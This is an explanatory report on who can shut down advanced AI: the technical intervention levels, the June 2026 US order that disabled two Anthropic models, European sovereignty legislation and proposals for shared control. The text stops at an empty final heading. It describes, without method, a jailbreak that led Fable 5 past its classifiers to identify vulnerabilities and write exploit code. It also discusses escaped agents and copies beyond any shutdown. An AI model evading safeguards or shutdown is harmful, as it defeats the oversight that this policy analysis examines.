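# Who holds the off-switch: rival claims by governments and companies over advanced AI, and proposals for shared control

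## What an AI off-switch is and why everyone wants their own

An AI off-switch is any technical or legal means of stopping or restricting a running AI system. The press and several bills call it a "kill switch", a term borrowed from factories, where one lever can halt every machine on the floor. AI has no such single lever, because a modern system depends on a developer, a cloud provider, a chip designer and a power company, often in different countries. Most of them can stop some part of the system, and governments can give orders to those that fall under their laws. During 2026 governments and companies argued openly over who should hold these powers, and they usually wanted the powers for themselves and feared anyone else having them.

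Suppose a hospital in France uses an AI model to draft discharge letters and flag urgent scans. An American company built the model and sells access to it over the internet. The model runs on American-designed chips in an Irish data centre owned by an American cloud provider. The developer can close the hospital's account, and so can the cloud provider if it handles the sale. The US government can order either company to do so. The French government can block the service inside France, but it cannot keep the service running if someone abroad shuts it off.

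Several of these parties could have good reasons to act. The developer would want to step in if criminals had taken over the hospital's login. American officials might think the model is dangerous, or want a concession from the French government. The hospital would want to be able to stop the model if it started giving harmful advice, but would not want anyone else to have that power, since they could stop it during a night shift.

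Real arrangements are at least as complicated. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that has remotely used around 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to train AI systems. The chips are American-designed and housed in a building in Indonesia.

### How a model comes to be running somewhere

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To make one, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does well at its training tasks. After training, the weights are for practical purposes the model. They form a very large file that anyone with a copy can run, given enough compute (the processing power that chips supply). Running a finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. The French hospital never holds the weights. When one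 of its doctors types a question, the text travels to the data centre, where chips run the model on it and send back an answer.

Running a trained model, known as inference, takes far less compute than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that this makes a model harder to stop, because the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. Stopping training also doesn't stop inference. A ban on new training runs, for example, would not affect a model already in use at a hospital. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) notes that once a dangerous model exists, limits on training matter less and the authorities have to restrict inference.

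### The places where someone can stop it

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts off-switches by "intervention level", from the hardware up to the software and communications that let a system act. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control over the switch and need not be the model's developer. Each level allows both narrow and blunt actions. The term "switch holder" is broader and includes anyone who can order a switch's use, which is usually the only sense in which a government holds one.

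User accounts, which the developer or the cloud provider controls, allow the narrowest shutdowns. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) or a whole company's account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. Account controls can also be very broad. In June 2026 an American order to shut foreign nationals out of two Anthropic models led the company to disable both for everyone, because it could not separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice.

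A developer controls a model's weights and inference software as long as it hosts them. It can remove the model's access to certain tools or withdraw the model altogether. It loses this control when someone else hosts the model. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The developer's contract governs what the firm may build and sell, but the developer cannot switch off the adapted agent.

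On the network, a narrow action blocks one internet address, which the hospital's own technicians can do. A broad action disconnects many addresses and involves the companies that carry internet traffic and the exchanges where their networks meet. Colgan and colleagues warn that missing a single path is enough to defeat a broad disconnection, and they consider the legal powers to compel one ill-suited, untested or both.

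A data centre's operator can disconnect one chip or the entire building. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" but considers a global one almost impossible. The local difficulties are mostly human, since an operator may refuse or be unreachable and a court order takes time.

Cutting electrical power is the bluntest way to stop an AI system, since it stops everything else in the building too. Utilities and grid operators control the supply, but cutting it is less dependable than it looks. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power, and conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity quickly.

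That leaves the chip itself, where the proposals are furthest from being put into practice. Most governments' influence over chips comes from export controls, laws that restrict the supply of goods or technology to foreign countries or nationals, which apply at the moment of sale. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* notes that an exporter has no mechanism to alter how a chip is used after export, whereas a cloud provider can change or halt a customer's access to rented chips at any time. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed closing that gap with chips that work only with a valid operating licence. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a similar idea, a chip that stops unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Whoever issues the licence or sends the message would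 then hold the switch, which would stop every program on the chip, whoever wrote it. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated the technology for this kind of control as low in readiness and the technology for data-centre controls as high.

The first task in an emergency is to find the right switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an order would have to settle: where the incident comes from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. If a criminal is using a commercial model, closing an account or blocking an address may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may take several broad actions at once, by owners who have never dealt with each other.

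### Three aims under one name

People who say "kill switch" may have any of three purposes in mind. One is the safety stop, which halts a system because the system itself is dangerous. OpenAI's revised emergency procedure is an example. Axios reports that an automated monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

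A cutoff denies certain users or countries access to a system, whether or not it keeps running for others, and a government can use one as leverage. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) gives an example from outside AI, in which the system's safety was not at issue. Washington sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and Khan reportedly lost access to an email account that Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to cut him off, then corrected that testimony after reports that Microsoft had warned the court to do so or lose the service entirely.

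The remaining purpose is protection against other people's switches. When Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, presented new legislation in June 2026, one stated aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. American bills of the same year, by contrast, would have developers build kill switches. Both uses of the term appeared in Britain within a fortnight. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) proposed guarding against a "foreign kill switch", chiefly by running frontier AI on local machines. Days later, Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that members of the House of Lords wanted the government to have its own kill switch.

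The protective programme is commonly called sovereign AI, meaning models, computing infrastructure and data that a country controls itself. It is hard to achieve in full. Chavez observes that even a European-owned service may run on American chips, software, models or updates. If the French hospital moved its work to a data centre in Lyon, the building would no longer be under foreign control, but nearly everything inside it would still come from foreign suppliers.

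A safety stop and a cutoff can use the same mechanism. The same command suspends the hospital's account whether the developer has found a dangerous flaw or Washington is in a trade dispute with Paris, and a chip that waits for a licence stops working in either case. The two look alike to the hospital, and the holder of the switch may be unable or unwilling to publish the evidence that would distinguish them. People interpreted the June order both ways within hours. Some European politicians called it a kill switch aimed at Europe, while Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, writes in *The Anthropic episode* that it was more probably a contested safety measure that reached foreigners because export control was the only legal tool available. Two years earlier, Castro (2024) had raised the same worry about switches in chips in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, warning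 that users at home and abroad would fear that Washington could shut down their computing unilaterally. Even a holder with honest intentions faces this distrust, because users also have to consider who will hold the switch next.

### Reasons for wanting sole control

Speed is the reason people give most readily for wanting their own off-switch. An engineer on call can shut a system down within half an hour, but two governments could hardly find the right officials in that time. One way Colgan and colleagues expect a shutdown to fail is that people take too long to agree that control has been lost. Each extra party that must consent makes that more likely.

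Governments and companies distrust each other with the off-switch. Governments doubt that a company will stop a product it is selling. Vermeer gives a reason: shutting down disrupts operations and weakens a competitive position, so there is an incentive not to use a switch even where one exists. Companies fear that officials will misjudge a technical flaw, or act for reasons that have little to do with safety. Part of the distrust comes from a lack of information. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic had not offered Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, access to its newest one. A government without access has to rely on others to judge whether a model needs stopping. Secrecy makes this worse, because sharing a switch means explaining why one wants to use it. That explanation could expose a government's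 intelligence sources, or reveal an unfixed weakness in a company's model to rivals and attackers.

The hospital wants its AI to keep running. Chavez proposes that when Washington cuts off an ally, AI systems behind essential public services such as health care should stay on. But the hospital would then depend on the switch holder's promise, and it might reasonably prefer not to. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, some business customers are already seeking a share of control by writing the right to stop a supplier's AI into their contracts.

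An off-switch also gives its holder bargaining power, though few holders mention it. The United States has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as the Emirates keep to agreed security terms, and officials have called the promise "ironclad". The promise matters to the Emirates because Washington could withhold the chips. A government that gave up its ability to cut off supply would have less to offer.

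Accountability is another reason to want one's own off-switch. Ministers answer to their own voters when a hospital system fails or an AI system does harm, and directors answer to shareholders. Neither can easily excuse the harm by saying that a foreign partner declined to shut the system down. They also face public pressure. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in the country's safeguards.

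The argument for sharing an off-switch starts from the limited reach of a national one. In September 2026, for example, the British government rejected calls for a last-resort power to shut AI systems off, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). A spokesperson said that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent its development or misuse elsewhere, according to BBC reporting reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). A month later ministers tried to extend their reach with a draft clause that would let them regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Yet *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December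 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed an AI law. A switch that Britain held jointly with the United States could stop a model in an American data centre, which no British law can do alone. In return, Britain would have to give Washington a say, and perhaps accept a threshold rule, under which nobody acts until a set number of holders agree.

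### What no switch reaches

Some systems cannot be switched off by any holder, even if all the holders act together. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, cannot switch off the copies. Nor can a developer switch off stolen copies of a model it meant to keep private. Barnett and colleagues think a system confined to data centres is fairly easy to shut down, but they are unsure whether shutdown is even technically feasible once a system has spread across personal computers. The remedies they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

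No foreign supplier can withdraw a downloaded model, which makes it attractive to the hospital but also defeats a safety stop. The protection is incomplete, because governments may restrict which models can be used. University of Surrey researchers note that Washington has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models in the US. If it asked allies to do the same, their main supply and their fallback would both depend on the US government.

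Other systems can be shut down, but so much depends on them that stopping them causes harm. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, expects that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and urges organisations to plan for one. For the French hospital, that means having a second supplier or staff who still know how to do the work without the model. Without such a plan, even a justified safety shutdown would harm patients, and whoever had to order it would have reason to hesitate.

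## The American order of June 2026 and Europe's response

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer, released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On Friday the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both from foreign nationals, and that night Anthropic disabled them for everyone. According to Chavez, Washington had never before used export controls to take a working AI model off the market. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

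Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use it to repair their own systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

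Amazon, which, as Tom's Hardware notes, has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, raised the alarm. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first official to hear of the jailbreak.

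Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports different accounts of Friday 12 June from the two sides. An administration official described hours of conversation, starting early in the day, in which the government failed to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The two sides also disagree about whether the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could be reached. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company had told the government he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

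The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before supplying either model to any other country or to any foreign person anywhere (News Times, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he also warned of criminal and civil penalties.

The order's terms left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners, because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company's older models stayed available.

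### The security case and the company's objection

Fable 5 was on public sale, and the government worried that if its safeguards failed, anyone with an account might get the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. One official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

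Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to submit new models voluntarily for government testing before release. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said it had not taken the request for fixes seriously enough. Anthropic's publicity didn't help, since the company had argued that the first Mythos was too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a first-day reaction from the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe it.

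Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It said it had received only verbal evidence. It also argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop every company's releases. It said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had joined it in attacking the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and nobody had found a method that broadly defeated them. A source close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix anything.

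Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order did not meet that standard.

The later evidence on the narrow technical question mostly favours Anthropic. The company reported that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but cybersecurity experts made the same point about rival models in an open letter to the administration. Christakis relays a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that prompted the alarm was misleading.

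The government also has some evidence on its side. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, and the National Security Agency both judged Anthropic's first round of changes inadequate. Officials may also have been worried about more than this one jailbreak. Even a harmless bypass, if found within three days of release, could reasonably make them wonder what a determined attacker would find with more time. But the government published no assessment with the order, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials reasoned this way or misread Amazon's report.

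### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and two weeks of technical meetings followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence terms if circumstances changed.

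On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to security commitments by the company. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. It promised designated government partners early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common testing standard for the industry.

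The company also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could learn it. No such scale existed in June, which is part of why the two sides disagreed about whether the same report described an emergency. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored close to zero on the first measure.

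Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the testing scheme, S&P Global (2026) reported. The scheme is legally voluntary, but a developer that declines must now consider the risk of an order like the one in June.

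### Why a contract is no protection

American law gives the US government two main ways to make a provider cut someone off. Under sanctions, the Treasury Department names a person or organisation, and American firms may no longer do business with them. Under export controls, the Commerce Department can forbid the supply of a technology to a named party, a country, a kind of use or a class of people. In either case, as Chavez stresses, the law overrides the provider's contract, so a company must cut off a customer even if it has promised them uninterrupted service.

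American cloud companies sell "sovereign" services meant to reduce this risk. Microsoft, for instance, has pledged to challenge any order to suspend its European operations and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if Microsoft had to stop. Chavez thinks such measures can slow a cutoff and make it harder to hide, but cannot prevent one.

The earlier case Europeans usually cite is the email trouble at the International Criminal Court. Washington had sanctioned only the prosecutor, Karim Khan, yet the whole court's Microsoft service came into question. Microsoft later corrected its first account of who had cut off Khan's email. If the reports that Microsoft warned the court are right, court staff may have closed the account themselves, but under pressure from a supplier that had to comply with American sanctions law. Responsibility is hard to assign in such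 a case because the court can blame Microsoft, and Microsoft can blame Washington.

Sometimes a threat to cut off access works without being carried out. In February 2026 the Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The Treasury never finalised the measure, but the day after the proposal MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation.

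The order to Anthropic used export controls in a new way. Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Just Security describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) indicates that applying one to a model people use over the internet was a considerable stretch. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, provided no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none.

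The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that there was a factual basis for fearing that these services would use the models, but finds no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers.

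In a letter to the department, members of Congress called the order a "significant new application" of export controls and asked what it meant for other AI companies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler gave the government's fullest public defence of the order when he testified in July. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", and he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had made one. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed this order, and said the law did not require them to. One department can therefore act quickly in an emergency, but it can also close a model to most of the world without having to persuade another.

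### Was it a kill switch against allies?

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who had already challenged EU–US data transfers in court, called the order a clear case of a kill switch. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country dependent on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi (*AI takes centre stage at G7*) that the order proved technological sovereignty "was never abstract".

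Christakis argues that they misread it. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, which would have affected Americans too. He finds no law that would clearly have let officials order the same thing. Export controls can restrict foreigners' access, but they offer no obvious way to stop an American using an American model at home. The main emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and they exempt informational material, an exemption that a text-generating service might invoke. The Defense Production Act is for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration can recall a drug. On his reading, the government used export controls because they were available, and the distinction by nationality came with them. In the 1990s, export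 controls also restricted sending strong encryption abroad while leaving Americans free to use it.

A detail Axios reported in July supports him. After reading the letter, Amodei phoned Lutnick to say that it effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official. If the government had been trying to keep the models for Americans, it would have wanted Anthropic to find a way to check users' citizenship.

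Christakis does not defend the method. The order applied to a French engineer protecting a hospital network but not to a criminal with American citizenship. Washington neither consulted nor warned its allies. A former American official quoted in the *New York Times* called it absurd to sell advanced AI chips to China while barring Canadians in the United States from a leading model.

Another theory is that the order was aimed at Anthropic. The company was already in court against the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against one firm or extreme hawkishness about national security. The administration publicly said that anyone connecting the order to those disputes was wrong, according to a Tom's Hardware article on the White House adviser David Sacks. The eventual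 settlement is fairly consistent with that denial, since Anthropic got its models back in return for safeguards and testing and made no announced concession on military use. But the bad relations may still have made officials quicker to act.

Christakis's argument is weakest on what happened after 26 June. It depends on everyone losing the models together, but Lutnick's second letter restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations, so defenders in allied countries were still locked out while their American counterparts were back at work. There is an innocent explanation, because a government can vet its own power companies faster than another country's. For a European bank, though, this was a cutoff in the full sense, because others had the model and it did not. So "clumsy safety stop" seems the better description of the order itself, and the European politicians have a stronger case about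 the weeks that followed.

### What came of the "trusted partners"

The order disrupted arrangements that were just taking shape. Anthropic had already given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including health, power and water providers. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, it also offered the EU access, but the order took it away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

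The leaders of the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, happened to be meeting in the French resort of Evian on 15 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed with Lutnick the idea of "trusted partners" who could use advanced American models despite the restrictions. Rose, Rinke and Payne, in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, cite diplomatic sources as saying that the partners might be countries or companies. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that Washington had a commercial reason to agree, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. He predicted progress within weeks. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, describes a more modest joint statement. In it, the leaders pledged closer coordination and assigned finance officials,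 regulators and cybersecurity experts to study AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

Access then came only piecemeal. In early July the European Commission was still hoping to get Mythos through Project Glasswing, and was using an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime. Before that month's NATO summit in Ankara, Washington was still deciding which allies could use the most capable models, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA did not get version 5.1, which was already out by then, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

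ENISA got access through talks between the Commission and Anthropic. This gives Europeans a useful tool but no say in when Washington may withdraw it. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, had asked for something closer to shared control. He told Axios that strategic partners should help set the controls and apply similar standards themselves, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

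Other politicians looked for partners outside the United States. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). A coalition of "middle powers" had already been discussed at an AI summit in New Delhi in February, and Chatham House suggested building one from the UN's July meeting on AI governance. Lagodinsky's consortium appears to remain a proposal. One obstacle is that the middle powers have little computing capacity to pool, since the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing, by the research group Epoch AI's estimate. Within a fortnight of the order, the EU and several European governments also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for securing the supply of chips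 and critical minerals. This deepened their dependence on the United States in the same month that they were complaining about it, though they may not have had a better option, since most of their data centres use American chips.

### The European sovereignty package

The European Commission had published Europe's main legislative answer, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. Its two main bills are a second Chips Act, for semiconductors, and the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission estimated that chips, data centres, cloud, AI and open-source software would need about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but had not settled where the money would come from.

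The cloud bill also bears directly on off-switches. It would sort cloud and AI services into four assurance levels and require public bodies to use higher levels for more sensitive work. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* sets them out:

| Level | What the service would have to show |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Its infrastructure is in the EU |
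| 2 | It is independent of non-EU countries |
| 3 | It meets EU criteria for ownership, control and personnel |
| 4 | Its whole supply chain is transparent and under control, with no interference from non-EU countries |

An American company can meet level 1 by building a data centre in Frankfurt, but that would not have helped in June, because the order applied to Anthropic wherever its machines were. Protection from such an order starts at a higher level, and according to Nolan, only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement, while the other 90% would stay open to all suppliers. The rules cover only public purchasing, so private companies could still buy what they like. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads a campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington.

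The June order strengthened the political case for the bill, but the bill is not yet law. Members of the European Parliament were still working on it on 11 November, pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026). The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated a week later, lists it as legislation in progress. Several European groups support the bill, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Some Europeans make the opposite complaint. Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the bill treats sovereignty as a matter of information security and will probably preserve the status quo.

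### Does European ownership remove the switch?

Chavez doubts that even a stronger bill would work. European ownership puts a provider beyond the direct reach of American orders, and Chavez grants that ownership rules are among the few tools Europe can use without American help. But export controls apply to the product wherever it goes, so Washington could still give orders to the provider's American suppliers. Chavez warns that Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return and fall behind in the meantime.

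This argument is right but overlooks that some American inputs can disappear much faster than others. Access to a model that Anthropic hosts can end in an evening, as it did in June. Losing software updates does harm over months, as security holes go unrepaired. Chips already in a European data centre would keep working after Washington banned further sales, unless they had built-in remote controls, which so far exist mainly as proposals. The ban would cause problems when the data centre needed to expand or replace its chips. A European provider running a downloaded model on its own chips is still exposed to American decisions, but it would have time to find alternatives or negotiate, which matters a good deal to the French hospital that needs its AI to work tonight.

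Mistral, the French developer that many politicians want to back, makes models that lag behind the American ones, so relying on it would mean accepting lower quality. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race, and suggested smaller models that run in smaller data centres. That may be good advice for writing a hospital's discharge letters, but it is less convincing for cyber defence, where an attacker with a better model can find flaws that the defender's model missed. Christakis similarly argues, against politicians who said Europe was better off without Mythos, that giving up one of the best defensive tools would leave European banks and hospitals easier to attack.

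### A promise from the switch holder

If Europe can't escape Washington's power to cut off its AI services, the remaining option is for Washington to limit that power. Chavez proposes rules that would do this for allies that keep security commitments in return. The US government could cut off such an ally only on stated grounds, such as sanctions evasion, transfer of technology to banned users, theft of model weights or a serious security breach. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and it would name the law it was using so that nobody could present a government cutoff as a company's own decision. It would first try lesser steps, such as slowing the service or handing it over under supervision, and services like health care would keep running throughout. A faster process would apply in narrowly defined emergencies.

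A separate rule would cover cases like June's, where the worry is a model's abilities and no customer has done anything wrong. The government would have to justify how broad its restriction is and choose the narrowest one that works. The rule would probably have forced officials to explain why they included British and French defenders. It might not have kept the models running, because Anthropic had no way to carry out a narrow order that took effect immediately. A few days' notice might have helped more, but an emergency track would let the government skip it.

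Chavez would start by writing these terms into individual deals under the American AI Exports Program, through which Washington gives diplomatic and financial backing to AI exports. Each deal would also bind the company, since suppliers can cut customers off on their own initiative, as SpaceX did when it limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellites. Europe would have a reason to accept. The cloud bill could shut American providers out of its middle levels, but it lets the Commission certify foreign providers, and binding American assurances would give the Commission grounds to do so. Terms that worked could later go into statute.

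The nearest existing model is the American promise to supply the United Arab Emirates with chips. It grew out of a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, to which the two governments later added security standards, audits and joint oversight. Most of those terms protect American technology from diversion. The promise of continued supply is not a law and covers one favoured buyer.

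Such promises are hard to rely on because the party making them keeps the power to break them. Chavez describes the problem as permanent power and temporary restraint. The statutes behind sanctions and export controls last until Congress repeals them, whereas a president can cancel an executive order in a day. On returning to office in 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order that leading developers share safety test results with the government. The June order came ten days after an executive order that expressly avoided a licensing system for AI models. An ally deciding whether to trust new rules would have both episodes in mind.

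Chavez answers that if Washington broke its public promise to the Emirates without a compelling reason, other buyers would notice and some would turn to Chinese suppliers. Macron makes the same commercial argument. The risk of losing buyers should deter a cutoff over a minor trade quarrel. It is a weaker deterrent in a serious confrontation, when a government may decide to accept that loss and an ally most needs the promise to hold.

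A statute would be harder to undo, but it would still need an exception for emergencies, and somebody would have to decide what counts as one. In June the government thought it faced an emergency, the company thought there had been a misunderstanding, and the evidence stayed largely private. Under Chavez's rules the same officials could have reached the same conclusion in good faith and acted the same evening. The rules would reassure an ally only if someone outside the Commerce Department could see the evidence and contest the decision, either before the cutoff or very soon after it. Chavez wants rules on notice and review but leaves open who would do the reviewing. If allied officials did it, Washington would no longer have sole control over the switch, but with American reviewers the allies would still be relying on a promise from Washington.

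## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

European governments fear that Washington could switch off AI they use, and in early 2026 the Pentagon had a similar fear about Anthropic. Pentagon officials argued that the company might disable its Claude models during a military operation, and they used laws against sabotage to bar it from defence work. Anthropic replied that it had no way to stop a model once the military was running it. The lawsuits that followed made public an unusual amount of detail about a classified deployment.

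### Two banned uses

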